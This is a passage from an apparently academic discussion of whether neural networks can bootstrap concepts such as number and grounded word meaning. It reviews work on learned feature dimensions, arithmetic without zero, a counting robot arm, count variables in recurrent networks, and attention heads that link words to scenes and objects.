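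Engineers could build some of this into the network, such as a fixed set of slots for objects. That would be consistent with Carey's theory, in which infants also start with some built-in structure, but it would weaken any claim that the network's concepts came from states produced by training. For the finished symbol to count as a concept, the network must also be able to use it in other tasks, such as comparing, adding and answering questions.

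A network could also give correct answers without bootstrapping, by learning each number word separately from labelled examples. To rule this out, researchers would have to teach the network where "seven" comes in the order of number words without ever showing it seven things labelled "seven", as Pepperberg did with Alex.

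## Bootstrapping in learning algorithms and trained networks

Carey's account of learning to count does not work out a learning procedure for the step where a child lines up the number words with sets of things. Clatterbuck and Gentry (2025), in *Learning incommensurate concepts*, suggest that some standard machine-learning algorithms already perform this kind of step. They present the algorithms as a possible mechanism for radical conceptual change and leave open whether human brains work this way.

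They start with a feature space. Each property the learner can measure is a dimension, each object is a point, and the distance between two points measures how different the objects are. If the dimensions are height and weight, people occupy one region and giraffes another, so *giraffe* is a region, while *height* is a dimension. Learning what giraffes are just marks off a new region, but acquiring a new dimension changes the distances between all the objects, and therefore which groupings seem natural.

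Quine proposed in 1969 that a child learns "yellow" by finding the edges of a region in an innate space of colours. A few examples are enough only if the child assumes that the region has a simple shape. A common assumption is that the region is convex, so any point on the straight line between two members is also a member. But if people could never change the space, convexity would restrict them to categories whose members resemble one another in simple ways. They could not learn "mammal", because whales lie closer to fish than to mice. Clatterbuck and Gentry propose that the learner uses labels to identify which objects belong together, then changes the space until those objects form a simple region.

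### Separating two groups with a new dimension

Suppose a learner measures two properties, x and y, of seven objects, and a teacher labels three of the objects A and four of them B. The last column of the table gives a third quantity, z, which the learner can calculate from x and y.

| Label | x | y | z = x² + y² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 9 |
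| B | −3 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 2 | −2 | 8 |
| B | −2 | 2 | 8 |

No straight line on a plot of x against y separates the As from the Bs. Any line that has the Bs at (3, 0) and (−3, 0) on the same side also has their midpoint, (0, 0), on that side, and (0, 0) is an A. A circle around the As would separate them, but the region left for the Bs would not be convex.

Clatterbuck and Gentry solve this kind of problem by replacing y with z. Every A has a z of at most 2 and every B has a z of at least 8, so the straight line z = 5 separates the groups on a plot of x against z. Each group now lies in a convex region.

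The line z = 5 corresponds exactly to the circle x² + y² = 5 in the original space, so one could object that nothing has changed. Clatterbuck and Gentry allow that the two descriptions may be mathematically equivalent, but they argue that the choice between them affects what the learner does next. A learner that keeps the old space and adds a circular boundary still judges similarity as it did before. If it instead adopts z as a basic dimension, it will form later categories in the new space, where different objects count as similar.

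### How dimension reduction fixes the change

The learner can make the change more permanent by discarding dimensions it no longer needs. The simplest method that Clatterbuck and Gentry discuss is principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the data vary most and describes each object by its position along that direction. Among people and giraffes, height and weight rise together, so the method can replace both with a single dimension, which Clatterbuck and Gentry call "bulk". A learner that began with only bulk might never work out that it combines height and weight.

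In the table, z accounts for about 77% of the total variance of x and z, and the two are uncorrelated, so principal component analysis would keep z and drop x. Each object is then represented by a single number, which changes the similarities between objects. In the original space, the B at (3, 0) is 3 units from the A at (0, 0) and 6 units from the B at (−3, 0). Along z, it is 9 units from that A and 0 units from that B.

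The change also affects how the learner classifies new objects. In the original space, an unlabelled object at (0, −2.5) is about 1.8 units from the nearest A and 2.1 from the nearest B. Its z is 6.25, which is much closer to the Bs at 8 than to the As at 2. A learner that copies the label of the nearest example would call the object A before the change and B afterwards. This difference answers the objection that the new dimension is only another way of writing down the circle.

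Principal component analysis does not use labels, so it separates labelled groups only when the difference between them happens to be the largest source of variation. A related method, linear discriminant analysis, uses the labels to find the direction that best separates the groups. Nonlinear methods can change the space more drastically. Isomap, for example, can unroll data that lie on a rolled-up sheet, so that points that were close together on neighbouring layers of the roll end up far apart.

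### Whether a computed dimension adds expressive power

Fodor could reply that z is only a combination of x and y. A learner that can square and add numbers can already express z, and the same goes for any dimension that a program computes from existing ones. By his strict standard, the learner has gained no expressive power.

But the learner in the example had a narrower ability. It could only draw straight boundaries, of the form ax + by + c = 0, and no choice of a, b and c produces a circle. Suppose it keeps x and y and adds z as a third dimension. The inside of a circle with centre (p, q) and radius r is the set of points where:

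z − 2px − 2qy + p² + q² − r² < 0

Only the constants are squared here, so for this learner the formula describes a flat boundary in three dimensions. The learner added one dimension to separate one pair of groups, and it can now form every circular category in the plane.

This gain depends on the learner's limits. So does the one Rule and Piantadosi describe, in which a mind with little working memory names a group of symbols and can then build longer thoughts. They report Rey's distinction between "functioning psychological expressive power", which is what a mind can put to use, and "semantic expressive power", which is what it could express in principle. Adding z increases only the first. Fodor's claim about the second still holds, but it matters little for grounding. If x and y carry information about real properties of objects, z does too, and training can give z a use that neither x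 nor y had alone.

In the example, a person chose the formula x² + y². Clatterbuck and Gentry took the example from support vector machines, which are algorithms that find the widest gap between two groups. Engineers normally decide in advance what kinds of transformation these algorithms may use. Clatterbuck and Gentry say that learners generate new dimensions from the data and don't have to represent them beforehand as hypotheses. This is true of bulk, and of a neural network whose hidden layer learns a useful combination of its inputs through gradient descent, but it is much less clearly true of x² + y².

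### What labels contribute

In this model, labels play the role that Carey gives to placeholders, marking certain objects as belonging together before the learner has any other reason to group them. Clatterbuck and Gentry cite a 2007 experiment in which Gary Lupyan and colleagues taught people to approach one kind of cartoon alien and flee from another. The two kinds differed only slightly, in the shape of the base and a ridge on the head. Participants who also heard the nonsense names "leebish" and "grecious" learned the distinction faster and more accurately than participants who had seen the aliens just as often without names, although the names gave no extra information about which aliens to avoid.

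Lupyan proposes that names move the mental representations of the two groups further apart. Something similar may happen with colours. Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue, and Russian speakers are quicker to tell two blues apart when the shades have different names. English speakers, who call both shades blue, don't show the same pattern.

Clatterbuck and Gentry apply the idea to *mammal*. A child who has arranged animals by appearance hears adults call whales, but not sharks, mammals. The child adds a dimension on which mammals have one value and all other animals have another. This moves whales away from fish.

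The learner can calculate z for an object that nobody has labelled, but this new dimension only records whether adults have said "mammal", so it has no value for an unfamiliar animal. To classify one, the child would have to connect the dimension to something observable, such as feeding young with milk. Until then, the child has stored other people's classifications without learning the concept behind them.

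The model also doesn't explain how labels come to apply to things, as Clatterbuck and Gentry acknowledge in a footnote. So it relies on labels that are already connected to the world, just as an image classifier relies on labels supplied by people. It is a theory of how a grounded label can reorganise a learner's other representations.

### The integers as a labelled scale

To explain how children learn the integers, Clatterbuck and Gentry rely mainly on the approximate number system, which hardly figures in Carey's version of the crucial step. They propose that a child associates the number words with approximate sizes. Because the words are all equally easy to tell apart, this association turns a blurred, continuous scale into one with separate, evenly spaced steps. Since the words and the sizes increase together, the child can combine them into a single dimension of number. This dimension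 continues in equal steps, so the child doesn't need to notice that each word means one more than the last.

Their main evidence comes from macaques. In 2009, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues rewarded the monkeys with juice for choosing the larger of two groups of dots. Choosing seven dots over five earned seven pulses. The monkeys separately learned an arbitrary list of 21 symbols, the digits 1 to 9 followed by twelve letters. F was the seventeenth symbol, so choosing it over X, the tenth, earned seventeen pulses.

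With dots, the monkeys became less accurate as the numbers grew, as expected if they were using the approximate system. With symbols, they still made more mistakes when two values were close together, but the size of the values no longer mattered. They succeeded the first time they had to choose between a group of dots and a symbol, so they had apparently placed both on the same scale.

These results are good evidence that symbols can sharpen an animal's sense of quantity. They are less informative about bootstrapping, because the monkeys received juice for every symbol and never had to infer the value of a new one. Children do have to infer this, and equal spacing among "one", "two" and "three" doesn't guarantee that "four" comes at the next equal step. Clatterbuck and Gentry build that expectation into the shape of the space. This is a reasonable way to describe an inductive bias, and it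 avoids Rey's charge that the child must already have the idea of a successor. But even with a perfectly even scale, a child would still need to count to tell whether a group contains seven things or eight, and the monkeys still had trouble placing complicated arrays of dots.

Clatterbuck and Gentry don't claim that children learn the integers in this way, and they agree with Carey that only developmental evidence can settle the matter.

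### Arithmetic without zero

A stricter test is whether a learner can extend what it knows to a number it has never used. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) trained neural networks on simple arithmetic with no zeros among the numbers to be added or subtracted, then tested them on problems that included zeros.

The main networks had the same design as GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, and had 124 million adjustable weights. Each problem contained two to four single-digit numbers, as in 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13, and the network had to produce the answer one character at a time. Zeng and colleagues generated 10,000 training problems. Problems with a 0 to the left of the equals sign, or with 0 as the whole answer, appeared only in the test.

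They also wanted to find out whether language would help, so they first trained one network on a large collection of web pages. To keep out arithmetic, they turned numerals into words where they could and removed texts that contained mathematical symbols, leaving numerals only in common dates and times. The remaining text may have included many uses of the word "nothing", but it contained no sums. A second network was trained on unfiltered web pages, a third had no language training, and a fourth was much smaller, with 800,000 weights.

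All four learned the ordinary problems, but their accuracy on problems with zero did not improve during 50,000 steps of training. Two openly available language models with about a billion weights each, Llama-3.2-1B and Pythia-1B, did no better when they had to learn arithmetic with new symbols for the digits.

#### What the networks had learned about "0"

The character "0" already appeared in answers such as 10 and 20, and made up 2.5% of the characters that the networks learned to produce. It was a placeholder in the ordinary mathematical sense, a mark for an empty column. Babylonian scribes used a symbol in much the same way, to distinguish 3,601 from 61, without treating zero as a number. The Indian mathematician Brahmagupta formally defined zero as a number in 628.

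The symbol 0 was also close to a placeholder in Carey's sense, since the networks had learned where it went among other symbols but not what it meant alone. The training problems contained a clue to its meaning. In 13, the 3 stands for the three left over after ten, and it means the same amount when it is added on its own. By the same pattern, the 0 in 10 should mean that nothing is left over, but the networks never made this generalization.

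Their mistakes help to explain why. When the correct answer was 0, one network that Zeng and colleagues examined gave −1 in 59% of its errors and 1 in 12%, so its calculations had usually come close to the right value. But when 0 was one of the numbers being added or subtracted, 41% of the errors matched the answer the network would have got by reading the 0 as 4, and 35% matched a reading of 5. The network could calculate a quantity close to zero and write "0" in the right column, but it had not connected the digit with the quantity.

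The training gave the network little information about where zero belongs among the numbers. "0" had appeared as an input only at the end of an answer, where the network's next task was to stop. It had never come before 1 in a list or been used in a calculation. Pepperberg, by contrast, had given her parrot Alex some information about order by telling him that 7 was bigger than 6. The experiment therefore shows that networks of this kind don't work out zero from its place in written numerals, but not that they would fail if taught where zero comes in the order of the numbers.

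#### How many examples the networks needed

Zeng and colleagues then mixed some problems with zero into the training set. With 64 of them, 0.64% of the total, the network that had learned from the filtered web pages solved more than 60% of the test problems. With 1,024, it solved more than 90%. The network with language training needed on average 48.5% fewer examples than the one without it to reach the same accuracy.

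The benefit is substantial, but its cause is uncertain. The networks may have carried over something from words such as "nothing", which would resemble the help that Carey expects from language. However, language training also reduced their errors on ordinary arithmetic, so it may just have given them a better starting point for learning any sequence of symbols. Zeng and colleagues did not compare language training with equally long training on non-language data.

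#### Other missing digits

If zero is especially hard because it is a strange number, networks should do better when a different digit is missing. Zeng and colleagues repeated the experiment, leaving out each digit from 1 to 9 in turn. The networks did best when the missing digit was 4, 5 or 6, and worst when it was 0, 9 or 1. In base 8, where 7 is the highest digit, the hardest were 0, 7 and 1.

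This doesn't fit well with the paper's statement that zero is a special case. Being at the end of the range seems to matter more. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the networks can interpolate but not extrapolate. A missing 5 has neighbours on both sides, and the network represents it similarly to them. Even then the result is often slightly wrong. When 5 was missing, about 80% of the errors on problems that contained it were consistent with treating it as 6, and when 8 was missing, 88% were consistent with treating it as 7. A network that estimates an unknown digit from its neighbours has something like an approximate position for it, but bootstrapping is supposed to give the learner the exact value.

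These were small networks by current standards, and they had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. Zeng and colleagues leave open whether larger models, or models that reason in steps, would discover zero.

### Number in earlier networks

The networks in the zero experiment dealt only with written symbols. Other researchers have trained networks to respond to the number of things in an image or a sequence. *Minimal Embodiment Enables Efficient Learning of Number Concepts in Robot* (Shangguan, Di Nuovo and Cangelosi, 2026) describes this work before presenting a new experiment.

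Rodriguez and Wiles showed in 1997 that a recurrent network, which updates an internal state as it processes each item of a sequence, could learn to count symbols. In 2012, Stoianov and Zorzi trained a network on images without labeling how many objects each contained. The activity of some units came to vary with the number of objects, similar to the activity of neurons in the parietal cortex of monkeys.

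Kim and colleagues reported in 2021 that similar units exist in untrained image networks. These units clearly carry correlational information without having content, at least on infotel semantics. Number affects their activity, but nothing has selected them for that reason or put them to use. They could be useful raw material for later training, as the approximate number system may be for a child.

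In 2018, Fang and colleagues found that recurrent networks learned to count in stages that resembled those of children. Pecyna and colleagues found that pointing at objects helped iCub, a child-shaped robot, learn to count. In 2019, Di Nuovo and McClelland reported that signals from a robot's fingers helped a network learn the digits, even when the signals did not match the network's visual input.

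### A robot arm that counts

Shangguan and colleagues followed up that strange result with a robot that has no fingers for counting, an industrial arm with a camera on its wrist. The arm moved to each of one to ten coloured balls in turn, and the system recorded an image and the arm's joint angles at each ball. A recurrent network received the images and two of the joint angles. It had to predict the joint angles at every step and give the number of balls at the end of each sequence.

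For comparison, they trained two networks on images alone. The first received only the last image of each sequence, and the second received an average of the features in all the images. Some versions of each network began with an image-processing component already trained to recognise everyday objects. The table below shows each network's accuracy after training on 10% of the data, or 94 sequences.

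| Network | No earlier image training | Earlier image training |
|---|---|---|
| Images and joint angles | 90.1% | 96.8% |
| Images and shuffled joint angles | 90.2% | 96.6% |
| Last image only | 75.4% | 60.6% |
| Average of all images | 77.9% | 61.0% |

The headline comparison, 96.8% with the arm against 60.6% with images alone, exaggerates the arm's benefit because earlier image training made the image-only networks worse. Features suited to recognising objects seem to have reduced the networks' focus on the balls. Without that training, the difference was smaller but still large, at 90.1% against 75.4%. It nearly disappeared when the networks trained on all the data, with scores of 100% and 97.6%.

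#### The shuffled joints

To test whether the network learned number from the arm's movements, Shangguan and colleagues mixed up the joint data during training, pairing the images from one sequence with joint positions from another. The network could no longer learn how the arm's position related to what the camera saw, and its predictions of the joint angles became much less accurate, but its counting was unaffected.

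On infotel semantics, content depends on which correlation explains success, so this result counts strongly against the idea that the network's number content comes from the joint angles. Shuffling removed the correlation between the joint angles and the number of balls in the matching images, but the network learned to count just as well, so that correlation can't explain its success.

It is unclear how complete the shuffle was. The paper describes it in one place as shuffling the joint-position "labels", which would ordinarily mean the angles the network had to predict, and in another as shuffling whole sequences of movements. If the input angles were still correct, some information about the arm could have remained. The argument is conclusive only if the shuffle covered both the input angles and the angles to be predicted.

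Shangguan and colleagues conclude that predicting movements acts as a structural prior, meaning that it pushes the network towards well-organised internal states whatever the movements are. But a simpler explanation is that the recurrent network could have got the right answer by counting its own steps, since every sequence with N balls had exactly N images, even when the joints were shuffled. Neither image-only network could do this, because one received a single image and the other averaged the images, which removes the length of the sequence. A fairer comparison would be a recurrent network that receives the same images in order but no joint data. Without it, we can't tell how much of the advantage came from the arm and how much from the recurrence.

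If the network counts steps, its final state might represent either the number of steps or the number of balls, since the two were always equal during training. A child who points once at each toy also relies on a match between steps and objects, so a state produced by counting steps could still represent the number of balls. But the child can notice having pointed at the same toy twice. Researchers could test whether the network also distinguishes steps from balls by letting the arm visit one ball twice or skip one.

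#### The order of learning

The recurrent network learned the numbers in order, starting with 1, and its accuracy on each number was close to zero until it learned that number. Shangguan and colleagues compare this pattern to children who pass through the stages of one-knower, two-knower and three-knower. The image-only networks had partial success with all the numbers from early on, which looks more like approximate estimation.

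The network's learning resembles children's only up to the most important point. Children stop learning number words one at a time after "three" or "four", but the network, which had labelled examples of all ten numbers, kept learning them one at a time. The version first trained on images still had trouble with 10 at the end.

Small numbers were also more common in the training data. Of the 1,188 sequences that Shangguan and colleagues recorded, 405 had one ball and only 40 had ten. If the 10% sample kept those proportions, it contained about 32 sequences with one ball and three with ten. When the researchers presented the large numbers first, the network still learned the small ones first. However, they changed only the order within each pass through the data, so the small numbers remained far more common. Short sequences are also easier to process.

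The researchers trained the network on all the data and plotted its internal activity in two dimensions. Each extra ball it counted rotated the activity pattern by about 31 degrees, so ten balls took it most of the way around a circle. This works well for numbers up to ten, but if the rotation continued at the same rate, a count of thirteen would end up almost where a count of one does. The angle alone would therefore not give the network a number concept that could extend indefinitely.

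### Number variables without number words

Orderly activity like this doesn't show that the network uses it to count. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for number inside networks by changing their internal states and observing the effect on the output.

Their task resembles one that Peter Gordon used to test people whose language has no exact number words. The network reads a row of symbols that stand for objects, followed by a signal to respond. It must then produce one response symbol for each object and stop. If D is an object, T the signal and R a response, the correct continuation of D D D T is R R R and an end marker. The rows contained 1 to 20 objects, in three varieties that the network had to treat alike. The training data contained no symbols for numbers.

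Grant and colleagues left rows of 4, 9, 14 and 17 objects out of training but included them in the evaluation. They analysed only networks that were right more than 99% of the time. The generalisation to these quantities is modest, because a network that processes five objects has already passed through a state in which it has processed four. But it suggests that the networks had not memorised a separate response for each quantity.

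#### Swapping the count

A programmer might solve this task with a single counter that goes up by one for each object and down by one for each response, and a second variable that records whether the signal has come. Grant and colleagues asked whether recurrent networks had learned this program. If they had, it should be possible to take the count from one run and put it into another.

Suppose a network reads five objects in one run and eight in another. The researchers copy into the first run only the part of the second run's internal state that is supposed to hold the count. When the signal comes, the network should then produce eight responses, although it read only five objects in that run. The intervention succeeds only if every later symbol matches what the program would have produced after the same change.

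The difficulty is to find the right part of the state, which in most of these networks was a list of 128 numbers. The count need not be in any one of them. The researchers therefore trained a rotation, Q, that describes the same state along new directions, and chose a group of those directions for the count. If h₁ is the state in the first run and h₂ the state in the second, the altered state is:

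h = Q⁻¹[(I − D)Qh₁ + DQh₂]

D keeps the chosen directions and sets the rest to zero, and I − D does the opposite. The formula combines the count from the second run with everything else from the first, then rotates the result back.

Grant and colleagues used two types of recurrent network, GRUs and LSTMs. Swapping the count produced the right behaviour in 94.6% of trials for GRUs and 99.3% for LSTMs. Swaps based on a program with two counters, one for objects and one for responses, succeeded only about 42% to 54% of the time. The networks had evidently learned something very close to a single counter.

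Swapping individual units worked poorly. In an LSTM with 20 units, a pattern across many units represented the count, though the activity of two units followed it so closely that an observer could easily have mistaken them for the network's counter. When the researchers swapped both, the output changed as predicted in only 39.9% of trials.

#### How far the variables behave like concepts

The counter has some of the features of a concept. It works for all three kinds of object and does the same job while the network reads and while it responds. The researchers can also change the count and the signal variable independently, so any count can occur in either phase of the task. This is a very limited form of the recombination that Evans required of thoughts.

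The counter also has a plausible content, which is the number of objects that still need a response. Training kept this pattern because it corresponded to that number, and the network uses it to keep track of that number. The researchers designed the task, but they supplied no number words or labels that the network could have copied. This makes the counter a better example of new content than NETtalk's vowels, whose output codes people had specified in advance. However, the counter counts symbols in a row, and the network has no access to anything those symbols might stand for.

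In other ways the counter falls short of a variable in an ordinary program. Swaps failed more often when the numbers were large or far apart, whereas a program can replace 3 with 17 as easily as with 4. Grant and colleagues therefore call the variables "graded" and "symbol-like". People show comparable effects of size and distance when they work with numbers, so something graded can still be a number concept. The networks also had more practice with small numbers, since every long row begins as a short one.

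Small changes to the task could also make the counter much harder to find. When objects and responses used the same symbol, the success rate for GRUs fell from 94.6% to 37.0%. It rose to 99.1% when the researchers replaced the rotation with a more flexible linear transformation. But with this transformation, the program with two counters also fit almost as well, at about 97% to 98%. The flexible method lets researchers control what the network does, but its success is less reliable evidence of which program the network has learned.

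Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, solved the same task differently. When Grant and colleagues replaced a two-layer transformer's internal state at its latest step with one from another run, its behavior didn't change in 96.4% of trials. It largely recomputed the answer at each step from the whole row, adding one for each object and subtracting one for each response, rather than keeping a running total. Grant and colleagues also proved that a transformer needs another layer for each step of a running total, so a shallow one can't keep a total for long. A transformer that writes out intermediate steps can get around this limit by using them as input. Correct answers are therefore not enough to show whether a network has a reusable state for *seven*.

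Even the recurrent networks can use their counter only to match one row to another. They can't use it to say which of two rows is longer, add two quantities or respond to the word "seven". Evans's constraint requires that kind of flexible use. A number word could still attach to the counter, though. The children Carey describes need a count list to get beyond three or four, whereas these networks reached twenty without one, after long training on a task that rewarded only exact matches.

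## How a model links a word to what is in the scene

Grant and colleagues' networks could count without number words, but for people to talk about a concept, it also needs a word that is linked to the things it applies to. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examines how such a link forms in small language models trained from scratch. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) from the tokens before it, and is not explicitly rewarded for connecting words with scenes.

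### Separate tokens for the scene and for speech

A written description of a scene and a remark about it normally use the same words, so a model could predict "book" in the remark by copying it from the description. Wu and colleagues prevented this by giving every word two entries in the model's vocabulary, one for the scene and one for speech. The model receives each entry as an arbitrary number, so it can learn only from training that scene-"book" and speech-"book" are related.

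The researchers used three sets of data:

| Data | The scene | The speech |
|---|---|---|
| Child-directed speech | Transcribers' notes about actions, events and surroundings | What children and adults said |
| Dialogue with captions | Written captions of photographs | Questions and answers about the photographs |
| Dialogue with images | Features that a vision network computes from the photographs | The same questions and answers |

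The first set comes from CHILDES, an archive of transcribed conversations with young children. A typical note records that a child takes a book from her mother, and the conversation about the book follows. The double vocabulary matters only for the first two sets, because the scene contains no words in the third.

To test models on child-directed speech, Wu and colleagues chose 100 nouns from a standard checklist of early vocabulary and used ten short contexts for each. A language model wrote the contexts and people checked them. In one context, a child asks for a new book in the scene line, and the speech line, "I love this", stops just before the noun. The researchers then replaced "book" in the scene line with each of the other 99 nouns, such as "toy", and measured how strongly the tested model still predicted "book" in the speech line. They trained each model five times, with different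 random initial weights and a different order of training data each time.

### Grounding information gain

The measure relies on surprisal, which is high when a model gives a word a low probability and zero when the model is certain of it. For a word w in a context c:

s(w | c) = −log P(w | c)

The grounding information gain of a noun v is the average amount by which the right scene lowers its surprisal:

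G(v) = average of [s(v | scene with u) − s(v | scene with v)]

The average covers all ten contexts and all 99 wrong nouns u.

Suppose a model gives "book" a probability of 0.20 after "I love this" when the scene line mentions a book, 0.04 when it mentions a toy, 0.02 for a box and 0.01 for a horse. With natural logarithms, the surprisal of "book" is 1.61 in the matching scene and 3.22, 3.91 and 4.61 in the others, which average 3.91. The gain is 3.91 − 1.61 = 2.30. Since e^2.30 is about 10, "book" is about ten times as likely in the matching scene as in a typical mismatched one.

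A noun can have a positive gain even if the model confuses it with another noun. If a dog in the scene made "dog" and "cat" equally likely in speech, and a cat did the same, both nouns would still have a positive gain, because the other 98 scenes would not make either word more likely. The measure holds the spoken word fixed and varies the scene, so researchers would also have to look at individual pairs to detect this confusion.

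### Which networks learned the link

The transformers had 4, 12 or 18 layers. Their surprisal fell steadily during training in all the matching scenes, but soon levelled off at a high value in the wrong scenes. Mamba-2 showed the same pattern. It is a state-space model, which updates a running summary of the text instead of looking back at earlier tokens. LSTMs that read in one direction showed hardly any difference between matching and wrong scenes.

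Wu and colleagues say the LSTMs failed because they compress everything they have read into one state, from which they can't retrieve an earlier item by its content. Compression can't be the whole explanation, since Mamba-2 also compresses what it has read. The LSTMs also had only four layers. Grant and colleagues' LSTMs kept an accurate count of up to twenty objects, so LSTMs can carry some information forward.

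The researchers also tested whether the link merely reflected how often the two tokens of a noun appeared together. They divided the training text into chunks of 512 tokens, counted the chunks that contained both tokens, and measured how well the logarithm of this count predicted each noun's gain. Early in training, the prediction rapidly improved, so the nouns with the strongest links were those whose two tokens often appeared together. Later the prediction got worse, although the gain kept rising. In the LSTMs, the correlation kept getting stronger, but there was little gain.

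Wu and colleagues conclude that co-occurrence can't fully explain the link. This is right about the counts, but it doesn't show that the model learns from anything besides co-occurrence. If "ball" appears in both forms in 5,000 chunks and "duck" in only 200, "ball" would have the stronger link at first, but "duck" might later catch up. The counts would then stop predicting the gain, even though the model had learned both links only from which tokens occur in the same contexts.

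### The heads that carry the link

Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. For each position in the text, a head computes a query and compares it with a key computed for each earlier position. The better the match, the more information the head copies from that earlier position to the current one. Every layer has several heads, and training determines what each one matches and copies.

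In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) described two kinds of head that work together. A gather head condenses a stretch of text, such as one option in a multiple-choice question, into a single token. In a later layer, an aggregate head retrieves what the prompt requires from these tokens. Bick and colleagues also found that state-space models learn a smoother version of this procedure without attention, which may be why Mamba-2 succeeded at linking words to scenes.

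Wu and colleagues looked for both kinds of head in a 12-layer transformer. They calculated the saliency of each attention weight, which is how much it contributed to the model's prediction error. They classified a head as a gather head if at least 30% of its saliency was on connections from earlier tokens to the scene noun, and as an aggregate head if at least 30% was on connections from the scene noun to the position just before the spoken noun. In one example, the scene line says that a child painted a picture of a horse, and the speech line is "my favorite animal is the". A single head, in layer 7, qualified as an aggregate head by carrying information from scene-"horse" to the final "the", where the model predicts the next word.

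The number of aggregate heads grew from almost none at step 500 to an average of 6.7 per test context at step 20,000, mostly around layers 7 and 8. To find out whether the model relied on them, Wu and colleagues set their outputs to zero. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers. At step 20,000, the surprisal of the spoken noun was:

| Heads switched off | Surprisal | Surprisal with random heads off instead |
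|---|---|---|
| None | 4.77 | – |
| Aggregate heads | 5.62 | 4.76 |
| Gather heads | 4.69 | 4.79 |

Switching off the aggregate heads lowered the noun's typical probability from about 0.85% to 0.36%, a factor of 2.3, assuming the logarithms are natural, as is usual in this kind of software. If they are base 2, the factor is 1.8. Switching off the gather heads did not lower the probability. Wu and colleagues suggest that their test sentences were too simple to need these heads, because the scene noun alone could predict the spoken one.

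The aggregate heads clearly matter, but random heads are a weak comparison. Most heads probably carry little information to the position where the model predicts the noun, so switching them off would make little difference. A stricter control would be to switch off heads that carry just as much information to that position from other words.

In this experiment the scene is text. A transcriber saw the book and wrote "book", and the model learned that one token, represented by an arbitrary number, makes another more likely. A model trained on English and French could learn in the same way that "book" goes with "livre". In Harnad's example, someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary also gets from one symbol to another. The result explains how a model can connect two kinds of token, but the link would amount to reference only if the scene token were already anchored to books.

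### The same test with photographs

In the third set of data, the scene consists of features from DINOv2, a vision network that other researchers had trained on images without any text. DINOv2 divides a photograph into a grid of small patches and computes a list of numbers for each. Wu and colleagues fed these lists directly into a new language model and kept DINOv2 fixed. They created a wrong scene by using an image generator to repaint the part of the photograph that showed the object.

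The 12-layer transformers again learned the link, though the gain was smaller. The correlation with co-occurrence rose and then fell, as it had with text. The researchers now classified a head as an aggregate head if at least 90% of the saliency from the image to the prediction came from patches inside a box around the object. After 300,000 steps, switching off these heads, about 13 on average, raised surprisal from 7.69 to 8.40, while switching off random heads raised it to 7.87. At step 20,000, switching off either group had given almost the same surprisal, 9.51 for aggregate heads and 9.43 for random heads, so the aggregate heads came to matter more than random ones later in training.

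The link to photographs was weak in absolute terms. With natural logarithms, a surprisal of 7.69 means the model typically gave the right noun a probability of about 1 in 2,200, even with the object in the picture. The number of aggregate heads accounted for about 85% of the variation in gain between nouns in child-directed speech, but only 18% with photographs, or 25% when the researchers lowered the threshold from 90% to 70%. One possible reason is that a head can pass the test by accident. If an object fills most of the photograph, a head that draws evenly on the whole image will get most of its information from inside the box.

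Wu and colleagues found heads with a similar pattern in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a much larger vision-language model (one that takes both images and text). They regard this as a case study and leave systematic tests on models of that size to later work.

The image experiment avoids the objection that the scene is only more text, but its grounding depends on two networks. The language model learned to attach "book" to certain features, while DINOv2's earlier training had determined what those features respond to. If DINOv2 did not distinguish books from boxes, the language model could not have distinguished them in the images. Similarly, the children Carey describes attach "three" to a model of three objects that their tracking system has built. The experiment leaves open whether a model needs images to have content about the world.

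### Which features belong to which object

Linking "book" to the patches that show books is enough to name a kind of thing, but not to refer to a particular one. Someone who asks for the red book wants a single object that is both red and a book. Psychologists and neuroscientists call the difficulty of tracking which properties belong to the same object the binding problem.

*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) defines binding as the information a representation contains about which of the possible objects are present. Suppose a picture shows either a red square and a blue circle or a blue square and a red circle, with equal probability. A representation that lists only the features present (red, blue, square and circle) is the same in both cases, so it lacks the one bit of information needed to tell them apart. According to the paper, vision and vision-language models bind features much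 worse than people do, especially when objects are crowded together or share features.

#### Patches of the same object

DINOv2 already supplies part of what binding requires. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to judge from the activations for two patches whether they showed the same object. On the large version of DINOv2, the probe was right 90.2% of the time, compared with 72.6% for always answering "different", since most pairs of patches come from different objects. A probe that multiplied features of the two patches together, much as an attention head matches a query with a key, did better than one that added up evidence from each patch separately.

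The probe's score depended on how the network was trained. It was 82.9% for CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, but only 76.3% for MAE, which learned to fill in missing parts of images. When Li and colleagues removed the same-object information from a network's activations, the network did worse at later tasks and at its own training objective, which shows that it uses this information.

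It is less clear that the information is about objects. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that two patches of one object become less likely to register as belonging together the further apart they are, until the probability levels off above zero. The signal is therefore weaker for large objects. It also separates two objects of the same kind less reliably than two of different kinds. Singal interprets the signal as local coherence with a limited range. This is the same problem as with the cows and the grass. Nearby patches usually belong to one object, so a network that tracked only local coherence would mostly be right about objects.

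#### Pointers to places

Vision-language models also have to connect these objects with words. Assouel, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms*, gave models a picture of several coloured shapes and a sentence that described all but one of them. To complete the sentence, a model has to work out which shape is missing and name its colour and shape. The researchers found three sets of attention heads that do this in order, and they confirmed the pattern in seven models:

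1. ID retrieval heads use each description in the sentence to find where the described shape is in the picture.
2. ID selection heads choose the position of the shape that the sentence has not yet described.
3. Feature retrieval heads use that position to fetch the shape's colour and form.

Assouel and colleagues call the positions "position IDs". A position ID acts as a pointer to an object and includes none of the object's features. The best evidence is an intervention from an earlier version of the paper, by Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025). They used pictures of four shapes in a square grid and asked for the colour of one. They averaged, over many pictures, the difference between the attention keys at two places, which removes anything specific to a particular colour or shape. Then they added this difference to the keys of the object at one place and subtracted it from the keys of the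 object at the other. The model then gave the colour of the wrong object 93% to 99% of the time, depending on the pair of places.

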